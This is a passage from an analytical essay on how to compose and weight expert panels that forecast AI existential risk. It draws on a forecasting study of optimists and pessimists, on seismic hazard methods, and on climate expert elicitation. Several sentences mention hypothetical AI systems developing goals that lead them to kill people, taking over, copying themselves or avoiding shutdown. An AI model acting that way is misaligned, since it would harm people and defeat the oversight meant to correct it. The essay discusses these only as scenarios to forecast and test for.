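The method weights the two outcomes by a combined chance of a yes, found by multiplying Blake's and Yael's odds and taking the square root, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, where the reduction is 5.35%, and report an expected gap of 21.48 points. By either calculation, the best question they found would leave about 95% of the disagreement.

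Blake's estimate hardly changes whatever the answer. Yael's does change, but by her own figures she should not expect to end up less worried on average. She sees a 31.5% chance of a yes, which would raise her estimate to 30.5, and a 68.5% chance of a no, which would lower it to 19.4. The weighted average is 22.9, her present estimate. The gap shrinks only because the calculation gives some weight to Blake's view that a yes is unlikely. If he is right about that, Yael will probably have moved part of the way towards him by 2031.

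Some questions would be expected to widen the gap. One asked whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. Of the questions due to be settled by then, this was the most informative for the median pessimist, but it gave the median optimist no information. The optimists would learn most if superforecasters changed their minds. A famous safety researcher called in to settle an argument would therefore probably persuade only the pessimist half of a balanced panel.

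These scores are fragile, since each comes from 11 people or fewer per camp and often from ten minutes' thought. One question asked how likely existential catastrophe would be if, before 2030, AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents. The median pessimist's answer was 37% in the ten-minute version but 17% in the hour-long version, which was below the camp's starting median. A critic writing in *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* thinks the project explained its forecasts better than others did, but the critic still could not use its cruxes to improve a model of the world. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes that readers will find better cruxes. It also points out that no single question is likely to bring together people who disagree this much, because if one could, they would already disagree less.

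### Where the camps agreed

Both camps thought AI would probably become very capable. The median optimist gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median pessimist gave 88%. But the optimists thought it much more likely that such AI would exist without being widely used, at 20.4% compared with the pessimists' 4%.

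The camps' median estimates also came closer when the question covered a longer period and a wider range of disasters. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked for the chance of at least one of three outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the human population, or a fall in average well-being below four on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Pessimists | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
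| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. A panel asked only about the whole thousand years would barely have had two camps. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median pessimist expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median optimist expected this by 2450.

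Agreement about the next thousand years doesn't help an official decide what to do this decade. But several optimists also thought the near-term risk was too high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If the organisers had asked what governments should do, some optimists might have sided with the pessimists.

### What kept them apart

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement, one of which was that the camps had not understood each other. In a survey after the project, each camp listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other camp had written about itself. The report calls this match moderate evidence against misunderstanding in one place and strong evidence in another. Moderate seems right, because a commenter on the institute's summary noticed that the optimists' account of the pessimist case left out the pessimists'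 first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

The crux scores show that different expectations about the next few years explained little of the camps' disagreement. Expectations about later decades mattered more. The camps disagreed about how soon AI would surpass people at everything relevant, how often AI systems would develop goals that led them to kill people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

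The last explanation was a difference in worldview. The optimists started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and thought extinction would require a long chain of things to go wrong. The pessimists thought humans would survive only if a long chain of things went right, because they started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The pessimists were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

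Commenters on the summary questioned whether this last difference was one of worldview. One suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has no precedent to cite and must argue from theory, while someone predicting continuity can point to the record. If so, the pessimists might reason quite differently about another subject. A second commenter replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them, and that the pessimists had more reason to be biased because their view makes their work extraordinarily important.

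Other evidence also suggests that the camps disagree more about how the world works than about what matters. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed opinions about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast and traced the differences to beliefs about cause and effect rather than to moral values.

### Camp and profession

Two camps of equal size can still differ in other respects. All 11 pessimists were domain experts and nine of the 11 optimists were superforecasters, so any difference between the camps might be a difference between professions. Superforecasters earn their title on questions that are settled within a year or two, where it often helps to ask how frequently similar things have happened before. They might therefore distrust a long theoretical argument about any subject.

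Separating the effect of profession from that of outlook on AI risk would take four groups, with optimists and pessimists from each profession. The study had only two optimistic domain experts, too few for the comparison, and no pessimistic superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that professional training, personality and social incentives may have played a part, and they propose checking whether the same people would reason differently about other subjects.

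Differences in profession alone do not always lead to disagreement. In a forum exchange titled *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive wrote that superforecasters and domain experts had so far been fairly closely aligned on how AI affects biological and cyber risks. They differed on extinction in the 2022 tournament, where nobody had sorted them by opinion. The median AI expert's estimate was 3% and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%, an eightfold difference. When the organisers later chose people for their opinions as well as their profession, the two groups' initial estimates differed by a factor of 250, although the new question also counted permanent collapse.

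The camps also prepared differently. The optimists had extra reading and expert sessions on the case for worry, and spent more than twice as long on the project. They had also been through the tournament, so the pool probably contained few people whom a good argument for AI risk could easily persuade. Their small shift is therefore weak evidence about how optimists in general would respond.

### The missing middle

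The organisers looked for optimists who put the risk below 1% and pessimists who put it above 10%. The median machine-learning author in the survey by Grace and colleagues put it at 5% and would have fitted neither group. A panel chosen for disagreement excludes people at 5%, who may accept parts of both cases and be able to say which parts.

Leaving out people with middling estimates is deliberate and sensible for some purposes, because comparing the two ends makes it easier to see which beliefs go with high and low estimates. But it also makes the link between beliefs and estimates look stronger than it is in the whole field, where many people hold some beliefs from each side.

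Sorting people into two teams might also harden their views. There is little sign that it did, since no pessimist became more worried and the medians moved slightly closer. But moderators had to step in a few times when exchanges turned combative, and Blake, who was seated as a skeptic, wrote "I consider that I'm risk concerned". Nobody ran a second group with moderates in it, so we can't tell whether including them would have brought more agreement.

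The make-up of a panel can also affect members' estimates directly. One optimist doubled a forecast because most of the others were higher, citing "wisdom of the crowds". But the organisers had recruited 11 people they expected to be above 10%, so the number of higher forecasts on the panel was no guide to opinion in the field.

Rosenberg and colleagues respond to such worries by saying that they kept the study small so that people could engage deeply. They concede that members of each camp disagreed among themselves so much that the study was measuring many sets of views, not two. They suggest that later projects might use a smaller group of people who work especially well together and have them meet in person over a longer period.

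An organiser could also keep the camps equal and reserve some seats for people in between. With eight pessimists, eight optimists and six moderates, the variance of the difference between the camps would rise from 0.18s² to 0.25s². The comparison would be modestly less precise, but the panel would include people whom the two-camp design leaves out.

### Later attempts at common ground

Adversarial collaborations in other fields suggest that small changes of mind are normal. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One said that people rarely change their minds and "just open them a little wider". All the respondents came from projects that had been published or were close to it, so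 the survey probably overstates the method's success. Those scholars could also run experiments to test their rival predictions, but nobody can run an experiment to test a forecast of catastrophe in 2100.

Writers with opposed views of AI have since tried to agree on something more modest than a probability. *AI 2027*, a widely read publication from April 2025, predicts that AI will radically transform the world within a decade. *AI as Normal Technology*, also widely read and published that month, predicts gradual change of the kind earlier technologies brought. In November 2025, five writers from the two groups published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that AI will behave like a normal tool until strong artificial general intelligence arrives, if it does. They also agreed that existing benchmarks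 would probably be saturated by 2028, but that AI would still fail at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029.

These sides match the pessimist and optimist camps only roughly, since they differ mainly over the speed and scale of change. The statement also leaves their main dispute unresolved. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the disagreement "paradigmatic" because the *AI 2027* side expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and thereby escape the limits that the other side describes. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology also has a section on why a middle ground is hard to find. Like the 22 forecasters, the two sides can agree on much of what they will see in the next few years and still disagree about what comes after.

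*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) favours turning polarised debate into joint work on concrete strategies, including a security architecture that keeps competing powers stable. Such work may suit a government panel better than another round of forecasts, because people can help design a precaution without agreeing on how likely they are to need it.

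The smallest balanced panel has two members. Boeree's *Anti debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy* describes an event at which Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ball discussed whether governments should regulate advanced AI. After a conventional debate, each had to argue the other's case as strongly as possible, attack his own and look for a solution that drew on both. This shows an audience whether each man understands the other. But with one person per side, the audience can't tell which of Kokotajlo's arguments other people who share his conclusion would reject.

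## The seismic-hazard practice: represent every defensible interpretation

Proportional and balanced panels divide seats between camps. Earthquake specialists in the United States developed another approach after two studies of the same nuclear plants produced conflicting results, partly because of one expert. Under their method, panel members weigh every serious interpretation of the evidence, including those they reject, and a small team is responsible for the result.

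### Two studies and one expert

In the 1980s the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) estimated the earthquake hazard at 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, did the same for most of those sites. Both consulted many earth scientists. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two sets of mean estimates differed significantly at most sites, although the medians were much closer. Several later studies looked for the cause, but none fully explained the gap.

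A hazard study estimates how often the ground at a site will shake harder than some level, a. For each place where earthquakes start, the analysts need the yearly number of earthquakes, ν, and the distributions of their magnitudes, m, and their distances from the site, r. They also need an attenuation model, which describes how shaking weakens with distance. It gives the chance that an earthquake of a certain size and distance will shake the site harder than a. The yearly rate of such shaking is then

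λ(a) = Σ ν ∫∫ P(A > a | m, r) f(m) f(r) dm dr

where A is the shaking at the site, f stands for a probability density, and the sum runs over all the sources.

Experts can disagree about every term, and modest disagreements can have large effects. Suppose two experts agree that a certain earthquake would typically shake a site at 0.05g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. They also agree that the logarithm of the shaking follows a bell curve, but one gives the curve a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other 0.9. The first expert then puts the chance of shaking above 0.2g at 0.3%, while the second puts it at 6%, about twenty times higher.

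Expert 5, one of LLNL's attenuation experts, had an especially large effect on the results. In its *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), the US Department of Energy (DOE) tried to make both studies usable at its own sites. A table in the guidelines, *Summary of LLNL/EPRI Ratio for Peak Ground Acceleration*, divides LLNL's median hazard by EPRI's for shaking of 0.20g. A ratio of one would mean that the studies agreed.

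| Sites | Median ratio, with expert 5 | Median ratio, without | Mean ratio, with expert 5 | Mean ratio, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear sites | 1.67 | 1.06 | 2.78 | 1.69 |
| Soil sites | 1.68 | 1.24 | 3.59 | 2.30 |
| Rock sites | 1.75 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 1.29 |
| All except the Gulf Coast | 1.62 | 1.01 | 1.99 | 1.22 |

Leaving out expert 5 removes nearly all of the difference between the studies at the typical site. But the mean ratios stay well above one, especially on soil, so expert 5 was only part of the explanation.

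Those ratios compare medians, and LLNL's means were more easily skewed by extreme results. LLNL combined its experts' answers in many ways, each producing one hazard curve. At the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, the highest 21 of 2,750 curves, fewer than 1%, accounted for about half of the mean. The highest curve implied that shaking would exceed 0.25g about once every eight years, which is hard to believe given the region's earthquake history.

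According to DOE's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* (1992), LLNL's mean was generally higher than at least 85% of the curves that went into it. The working group decided that neither study's mean should serve as the single curve in a risk assessment. It also noted that the studies had used some of the same experts and broadly similar inputs, and concluded that the key difference was how they assessed uncertainty.

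A draft of the department's guidelines left expert 5 out when calculating design values, and a later version put the expert back. The guidelines discussed many studies that supported leaving expert 5 out, but the department preferred a cautious bias until someone resolved the gap between LLNL and EPRI, which it expected to take another 18 months to two years. A reviewer, whose comments DOE (1992) published with the guidelines, objected that this raised the design figure by 25% to 40%. The reviewer wrote that engineers tend to add a little caution at every step, which can make the final requirements two or three times higher. The department had kept expert 5 because of the effect on the design values, and it had no agreed way to decide how much weight the expert's reasoning deserved.

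### Agreeing about how experts disagree

In 1993 the Department of Energy, the NRC and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose seven members were Budnitz and colleagues, to recommend a better method. The committee concluded that the conflicting results owed more to procedure than to earth science. LLNL had kept discussion among its attenuation experts to a minimum because its staff did not want to influence anyone's choice of model. At EPRI, a few people from one consulting company had chosen and weighted three attenuation models. Earlier studies had also tended to fix the rule for combining answers in advance, and sometimes left nobody clearly responsible for the result.

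The committee distinguished four kinds of consensus. The examples from AI risk in this table are invented.

| What everyone on the panel accepts | Example |
|---|---|
| One model or one value | "The risk by 2100 is 5%." |
| One probability distribution for an uncertain quantity | "There is a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2045." |
| A distribution that represents the panel | "Half of us are near 20% and half are near 0.12%." |
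| A distribution that represents the whole scientific community | "If all the experts had studied this, a quarter of them would say more than 10%." |

SSHAC aims for agreement on how views are distributed across the expert community, which people can reach even if they disagree about earthquakes. It considers this potentially the easiest kind of agreement to reach.

Budnitz and colleagues also separated several jobs that earlier panels had mixed. A proponent argues for one model. An evaluator questions the proponents and judges how credible each model is. A resource expert supplies specific knowledge, such as a map of nearby faults. An integrator turns the evaluators' judgements into one distribution and is responsible for the result. The same person can change jobs between stages, as long as everyone knows which one she is doing.

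Proponents explain and defend their models at workshops and don't need a seat on the panel. Evaluators sit on the panel and must be willing to stop arguing for a favourite theory. The organisers of a seismic study at Yucca Mountain, the proposed burial site for nuclear waste in Nevada, made this willingness a condition of selection and could consider removing anyone who became a proponent of one model to the exclusion of all others.

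In the most elaborate studies, which the committee calls Level 4, the evaluators first give their own best estimates and say how uncertain they are. They then estimate what the whole expert community would conclude if everyone in it had seen the same data and joined the same discussions. An evaluator can therefore defend both her own estimate and a higher one for the community.

The committee tested these ideas in workshops on ground motion. The experts differed on which model they would use if they could use only one, but gave remarkably similar answers when asked to spread weights across all the models. One participant said, "It is astonishing how much everyone now agrees." This is good evidence that the method can reduce disagreement, though it comes from the method's designers, and the experts could compare the models' predictions for the same earthquake.

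If the evaluators cannot agree on a distribution for the community, the integrator's next choice is to weight them equally. That is fair only if they are equally credible, make up an unbiased sample of the community, and are either fully independent of one another or equally dependent. SSHAC considers independence virtually impossible among experts in one field, so it tries to make them equally dependent by showing them all the same models and data. Such a panel is therefore more useful for examining a range of interpretations than for cancelling out individual errors.

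### One in five or one in a hundred

The hardest case is an expert whose answer alone could change the result. In *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998) call an expert an outlier only if the expert's interpretation is both far from those of the other panellists and not supported by data or reasoning that the others find solid.

The committee gives the example of an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the Modified Mercalli scale, would occur throughout the north-eastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give this view a fifth of the total weight. But an integrator who cut that weight on her own judgment would be imposing her own scientific opinion. The committee proposes asking how common the view is among seismologists beyond the panel. If the panel agrees that only one seismologist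 in a hundred would hold it, the integrator can give it a weight of 1/100.

Suppose four panellists put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 10,000 and the outlier puts it at 1 in 100.

| Weight on the outlier | Average yearly chance |
|---|---|
| 1/5 | 1 in 481 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 5,025 |
| None | 1 in 10,000 |

The lower weight cuts the average about tenfold, but an expert with 1% of the weight still accounts for half of the average because their estimate is a hundred times higher than everyone else's.

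Budnitz and colleagues also use algebra to justify giving less weight to someone who insists on a single model. They start with a panel of n people, one of whom is the only believer in his model. They then add n − 1 experts, one sharing the views of each of the other panellists. The enlarged panel has 2n − 1 members, so the lone believer deserves a weight of 1/(2n − 1) and each of the other positions deserves 2/(2n − 1). On a panel of five, his share falls from 20% to 11%, and it would keep falling if more experts joined and none of them shared his view.

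This argument depends on how many people agree with him and would apply even if he turned out to be right. The committee presents that as an advantage, since asking whether a view is representative is less threatening than asking whether it is correct. But the definition of an outlier also requires the view to lack good support. It is hard to see why a view without good support should get even 1%, and a lack of followers seems a poor reason to reduce a well-supported view's weight to 1%.

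The procedure also treats high and low estimates differently in practice. The committee sees no point in reducing an expert's weight when that would barely change the answer, which is the case when the expert's estimate is very low. If the fifth panellist in the example had said one in a million, the equally weighted average would have been about 1 in 12,500, close to the other four panellists' estimate. So an integrator has much more reason to challenge an extreme pessimist than an extreme optimist. That saves effort, but pessimists on an AI panel could fairly complain that only they had to defend their place.

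Sometimes fixed weights don't suit the problem. The committee describes two experts whose distributions differ because one relies on evidence the other considers irrelevant. The integrator studies their arguments and decides that the evidence is probably irrelevant at very low values but might matter at moderate ones. She draws a new curve, shows it to both experts and adjusts it after hearing their objections. The final report includes all the curves and the reasons for them. This method makes better use of what the experts know than an average would, but it depends heavily on the integrator's judgement.

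### Judging interpretations instead of counting experts

The wording of SSHAC's goal has changed. In 1998, Budnitz and colleagues wanted to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that the informed technical community would hold if all of it took part in the study. Roughly, the centre is the middle of the distribution, the body is how most of the probability is spread, and the range is how far the extremes reach. NRC's 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* keep the centre, body and range but refer to "technically defensible interpretations" rather than the community's interpretations.

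The two wordings overlap. The 1997 report already asked for the range of "technically supportable interpretations", and its informed community was always partly hypothetical, since real experts have not all seen the same data and argued about it. But an integrator would handle a rare opinion differently under each wording. Under the earlier one she asks how many informed experts would share it, and under the later one whether it stands up to challenge.

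The 1997 report gives an example of such a challenge. A geologist who studies ancient earthquakes argues that large ones strike the Wabash Valley, on the border of Illinois and Indiana, every 250 to 500 years on average. The integrator asks how the geologist identified the earthquakes, what shows that they were large, how uncertain their dates are, and what other experts think of the evidence. If only one geologist in a hundred had reached this conclusion, a rule that weighted interpretations by their share of supporters would give it 1%. An integrator who judged the interpretation itself could give it much more weight if the answers were convincing, or leave it out if they were poor.

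Giving even a small weight to an indefensible argument can change the result substantially. In the eight-week study of AI risk, the optimists' median estimate was 0.12% and the pessimists' was 20%. An integrator who thought the pessimists' case indefensible, but gave it a 1% weight out of politeness, would report a mean of 0.32%, nearly three times the optimists' figure. That mean would misstate her conclusion, and if she does think the case deserves 1%, she should explain why.

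The 2018 guidelines divide the work into evaluation, integration and documentation. The NRC defines evaluation as considering the complete set of relevant data, models and methods that the wider technical community has proposed. In integration, the team builds the distribution used in the hazard calculation. The guidelines describe three workshops: one on the important issues and available data, another on rival models and methods, and a last one where the team gets feedback on its preliminary results. The documentation has to explain the process, data and models well enough for an outsider to follow them.

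A peer review panel follows the work throughout. Budnitz and colleagues recommended this because a reviewer who first sees a study at the end may find a mistake that would take months to fix. They admitted that reviewers who take part for so long may lose some of their independence.

The original committee concentrated on Level 4 studies, in which the integrator elicits judgements from a panel of evaluators. The NRC has since put more effort into guidance for Level 3 studies, in which a small integration team brings proponents and resource experts together to argue, then does the evaluating itself. A Level 3 study has no panel of separately elicited evaluators, so there are no seats to divide between camps. Arguments about membership move to the choice of the integration team and its reviewers.

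It is hard to tell whether a study of this kind has succeeded. The committee's own test was whether separate groups following the method would get comparable results, meaning results whose broad uncertainty ranges overlap. But two groups can pass by making their ranges wide enough. One panel might put the risk of an AI catastrophe between 0.1% and 20%, and another between 1% and 50%. These ranges overlap, but a government might respond to them very differently.

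A National Academies panel had asked the committee to document how it drew its lessons from earlier hazard studies. The committee said it had reviewed many, but the panel complained that the committee's report gave no such details and cited no earlier analyses except those by LLNL and EPRI. The committee also acknowledged in 1997 that nobody had yet fully carried out its Level 4 procedure. Krinitzsky, in *Earthquake Probability in Engineering*, questions the common assumption that several heads are better than one, and warns that the results of consulting many experts may surprise people who have not tried it.

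The NRC reports uses of the method in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan. In the United States, the organisations behind the rival studies began to work together. DOE, EPRI and NRC's *Central and Eastern United States Seismic Source Characterization for Nuclear Facilities* was a joint study of where earthquakes start in the region that LLNL and EPRI had assessed separately. While it was in progress, the US Geological Survey published a review of earlier SSHAC projects, with recommendations on how to choose a study's level and participants (USGS, 2009). Joint sponsorship makes it harder for a sponsor to dismiss an answer it dislikes, though it doesn't prove that the answer is right.

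### Could an AI risk panel do the same?

Budnitz and colleagues believed their principles would apply equally well to volcanoes, floods, nuclear plant safety and climate change, and a study of volcanic hazard in Nevada soon used the process. AI risk would be a harder test of those principles than any of these subjects.

The method would change who sits on the panel. Paul Christiano and Yann LeCun have publicly argued for different views of AI takeover, so both would probably appear as proponents. The evaluators would be people able to question both men and weight each case. SSHAC also treats experts with a motive to distort their judgements as possible proponents, because their arguments may still be useful. In AI, that could apply to employees of companies that profit from public confidence and to staff of organisations that raise money because people are worried. Barring all of them from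 evaluating would leave far fewer evaluators who know the subject well.

Asking evaluators to take both cases seriously also affects the two camps unequally. If an optimist whose estimate is 0.12% puts a weight of 5% on the pessimists' figure of 20%, her estimate rises to 1.1%, about nine times what it was. A pessimist who puts 5% on the optimists' figure goes from 20% to 19%. A rule that every evaluator must give some weight to every model would therefore push the panel's average up, whatever the evidence.

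The calculation may exaggerate the effect, because the optimists' 0.12% probably already includes some allowance for the chance that the pessimists are right. If it does, the median optimist, after 80 hours of study and debate, gave the pessimists' case a weight of at most 0.6%. An organiser might decide that she was behaving as a proponent and replace her. She could reply that she had considered the case carefully and found it very weak. The Yucca Mountain rules allowed organisers to question the place of a panellist who excluded all other models. Organisers of an AI panel would need great care in doing this, because replacing optimists for being too confident would raise the average again.

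Seismologists can also compare their models with a shared body of evidence. Budnitz and colleagues warn against attenuation models that predict much more scatter than instruments have recorded. They say thousands of years of earthquake records for a site would remove nearly all the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

Some parts of the AI question are more like earthquakes, because researchers can test them repeatedly. For example, they can check whether each new AI model copies itself or avoids being switched off. A panel could break the risk into steps, as hazard analysts do, and judge the interpretations of each step separately. But the eight-week study suggests that such tests would resolve little of the disagreement, because the camps also disagreed about how society would respond over several decades, which researchers cannot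 test in advance.

Without shared tests, the panel would have to decide what makes an argument about AI defensible. A strict judge might reject any argument that depends on several untested theoretical steps, which would remove much of the pessimists' case. Another might remove much of the optimists' case by refusing to infer anything from the slow spread of earlier technologies, because none of them could do research. A lenient judge would admit both kinds of argument, leaving the panel with roughly its original disagreement but a clearer record of the reasons for it.

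The integrator would therefore have a lot of power. Budnitz and colleagues expected the role to go to two or three people who between them understood the science, the hazard calculation and how to elicit probabilities. They insisted that the integrator was not a "super-expert" with the final say on which model was best. An AI version might combine one researcher from each camp with a specialist in elicitation. If the two researchers could not agree, the specialist would in effect decide the answer, despite probably knowing the least about AI.

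Peer review could limit that power. During the project, reviewers from both camps could check whether the team had stated each camp's arguments fairly. In the eight-week study, a pessimist who reviewed a draft could have caught the argument that the optimists left out of their summary of the pessimist case. The reviewers would not need to like the final distribution, as long as they agreed that the team had understood the arguments it was weighing.

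Nuclear companies have a reason to accept a result they dislike, because they need to satisfy a regulator. The NRC describes its guidelines as an acceptable framework for carrying out its recommendations on seismic hazard, so a company that follows them can expect the regulator to accept the method. An AI panel set up by a charity or a university gives the losing side no comparable reason to accept its result. A government could give them a stronger reason if it said beforehand how it would use the result.

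The method is also slow and expensive. Budnitz and colleagues mention sponsors who can spend a million dollars or more on a hazard analysis and the science behind it, and wanted the results to stay stable for five to ten years unless important new information appeared. The NRC's 2018 guidelines include rules for deciding when to refine, revise or replace an old study. An AI panel would need to apply such rules far more often, because important new information about AI appears all the time.

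An organiser could easily borrow one part of the method under any seating plan. After the discussion, each member could give her own estimate and the distribution of estimates she would expect if every expert in the field had studied the same evidence. The IDEA protocol already collects estimates before and after discussion, so this would add only one question. If optimists and pessimists gave similar distributions, the organiser would have an estimate of informed opinion that depended much less on who was on the panel. If each camp expected informed experts to adopt its own view, the organiser would learn that the camps disagree about what informed experts would believe, as well as about AI.

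## The case for reporting the camps apart

In a seismic study, an integrator has to combine rival interpretations into one distribution. Under the fourth position, the panel skips that step and reports the camps separately, so readers decide how far to trust each camp. Adding an optimist then changes only the optimists' figure, so the division of seats matters much less.

### Keith's argument against combining

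The climate researcher David Keith made the classic case for reporting the camps apart. In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), he argued that difficulty in combining opinions is a "warning flag", and that analysts who run into it should look for another kind of analysis rather than a better formula.

He starts by objecting to headcounts, because averaging across experts treats the share who hold a view as the probability that the view is correct. The problem is worse on a small panel, because whoever picks the members also sets the weights, usually without saying so.

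Keith also distinguishes between estimates of a parameter, which analysts can average, and rival models of how the world works, which they cannot. Morgan (2003), in *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty*, gives examples of both. The price of electricity from Pennsylvania's coal plants in January 2020 was an uncertain parameter when he wrote. Experts who agree about how the market works can reasonably average their price estimates. The effect of warming on rainfall at middle latitudes is a question about models, since scientists may disagree about which physical processes will control it. If one model predicts 20% more rain and another 20% less, the average is no change, which neither model predicts.

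That example shows that analysts shouldn't average the two predictions into one value, but they could still keep both and give each a probability. Morgan recommends something like this when analysts can list all the possible models. When they can't assess the probabilities, he suggests giving bounds on the outcome. So the obstacle to combining rival models is that nobody knows how much weight each deserves.

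Finally, Keith complains that climate analysts too often prepare tools for "a benevolent world dictator" who will do a cost-benefit analysis. Such a ruler would need one probability for each outcome, so combining the experts' estimates would make sense. But no such ruler exists, and Keith thinks other kinds of analysis usually suit the real readers better. His argument leaves room for combining estimates when experts share a model and differ over a parameter, or when one person does have to weigh everything at once.

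*Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008) lists research planners, people who assess the impacts of climate change, officials who set emissions policy, and investors in things that last for decades among the real readers. It was a draft chapter of the US Climate Change Science Program's report *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty*, by Morgan, Dowlatabadi and colleagues, to which Keith contributed.

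A research planner mainly wants to know where the experts disagree, and an average hides that. People assessing impacts can repeat their calculations with each expert's figures. Officials negotiating with other governments will meet advisers who chose different experts and who will accept a combined number only if they accept its weights. The investor comes closest to Keith's dictator. A city building a sea wall, for example, has one budget and must choose one height.

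### Sixteen climate scientists

Keith had recently faced the problem himself, in a study published in 1995 for which he and Granger Morgan interviewed 16 leading US climate scientists. Each scientist gave a full probability distribution for climate sensitivity, which is how much the Earth would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The chart of their answers has a separate row for each scientist, showing the range they thought possible, the middle half of their distribution, and their mean and median.

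*Hierarchical fusion of expert opinions in the Transferable Belief Model* (Ha-Duong, 2008) reprints the answers and sorts the scientists into four groups by the shape of their distributions. At the time, most scientists expected a value between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The table gives each group's average probabilities.

| Group | Experts | Below 1.5°C | 1.5 to 4.5°C | Above 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
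| Allowed for both cooling and extreme warming | 3 | 28% | 52% | 20% |
| Allowed for extreme warming but not cooling | 4 | 17% | 65% | 18% |
| Ruled out cooling and anything above 6°C | 8 | 15% | 79% | 6% |
| Certain of a low value | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| All 16 | 16 | 23% | 65% | 11% |

The bottom row makes the field look moderately confident, with some doubt on either side. It doesn't show that one scientist was certain the answer lay below 1.5°C, or that three others saw at least a 10% chance that extra carbon dioxide would cool the planet. The scientist who was certain supplied more than a quarter of the 23%. If Keith and Morgan had invited a second scientist with the same view, the figure would have risen to 28%, even though nobody would have learned anything new about the climate.

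CCSP points out that the outlier in such a group may be the one who is right. It recommends working out what each expert's view would imply for the decision, so that officials can see whether the disagreement matters. In this case the dissenter was almost certainly wrong, since later evidence has made values below 2°C hard to defend. The average, which put most of its probability in the middle range, would have been a good guide, but a reader in 1995 could not have known that.

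Morgan reached similar conclusions in slides from 2014 that draw on his article *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*. He says that he and his colleagues have used their own judgment and reading of the literature to find experts from every major perspective, though more formal methods exist. He thinks it is generally better to show the range of answers than to combine them, because when experts rely on very different models, a combined distribution may not represent anyone's view.

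He is firmest about calculations whose output does not rise in a straight line with the inputs, where he says analysts should definitely not combine the experts' answers first. A risk model that multiplies probabilities is a simple example. Suppose one expert gives a 90% chance that AI systems develop dangerous goals and a 1% chance that society then fails to stop them, while another expert gives 1% and 90%. Both put the overall risk at 0.9%. If an analyst averages their answers to each question before multiplying, the result is 0.455 × 0.455, or 21%, about 23 times what either expert believes. Many AI risk models break catastrophe into steps like this, so analysts should run each expert's answers through the whole model before averaging.

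### Belief and plausibility

Ha-Duong wanted to summarise the 16 scientists' views without letting the largest group decide the result. He argues that scientists should judge theories on their merits, and that the number of people behind each view should matter only later, when society makes a decision.

His method replaces a single probability with two numbers. Belief measures how strongly the evidence supports an outcome, and plausibility measures how far the evidence is from ruling it out. For the half-seen die described earlier, the belief in rolling a star is one in six and the plausibility is four in six. The gap between them is due to ignorance, and it closes once you have seen every side.

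Formally, a person divides a total of 1 among sets of outcomes. Some of it may go to "catastrophe", some to "no catastrophe", and some to "either", meaning that the person cannot say. If m(A) is the amount on a set A, then

belief in X = the sum of m(A) over every set A that lies entirely inside X

plausibility of X = the sum of m(A) over every set A that overlaps X

Some evidence suggests that experts think in this looser way. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* tested whether climate scientists' choices obeyed the rules of ordinary probability. Even for a much-studied quantity, a "non-negligible proportion" of the scientists broke those rules, because their knowledge was too ambiguous to fit a single probability.

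### Combining schools of thought

Ha-Duong first sorts experts into schools of thought, each with its own explanation of how the world works. Members of a school have usually read the same papers, so he combines their opinions with a rule called the cautious conjunction, which avoids counting shared evidence twice. If two colleagues each put 0.6 on the same outcome and leave 0.4 undecided, a rule that treated them as independent would raise the support to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. The cautious rule leaves it at 0.6, as it would if ninety people held that same view.

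He assumes that at least one school is right, without saying which, and combines views across schools by taking their union. The result rules out an outcome only to the extent that every school does.

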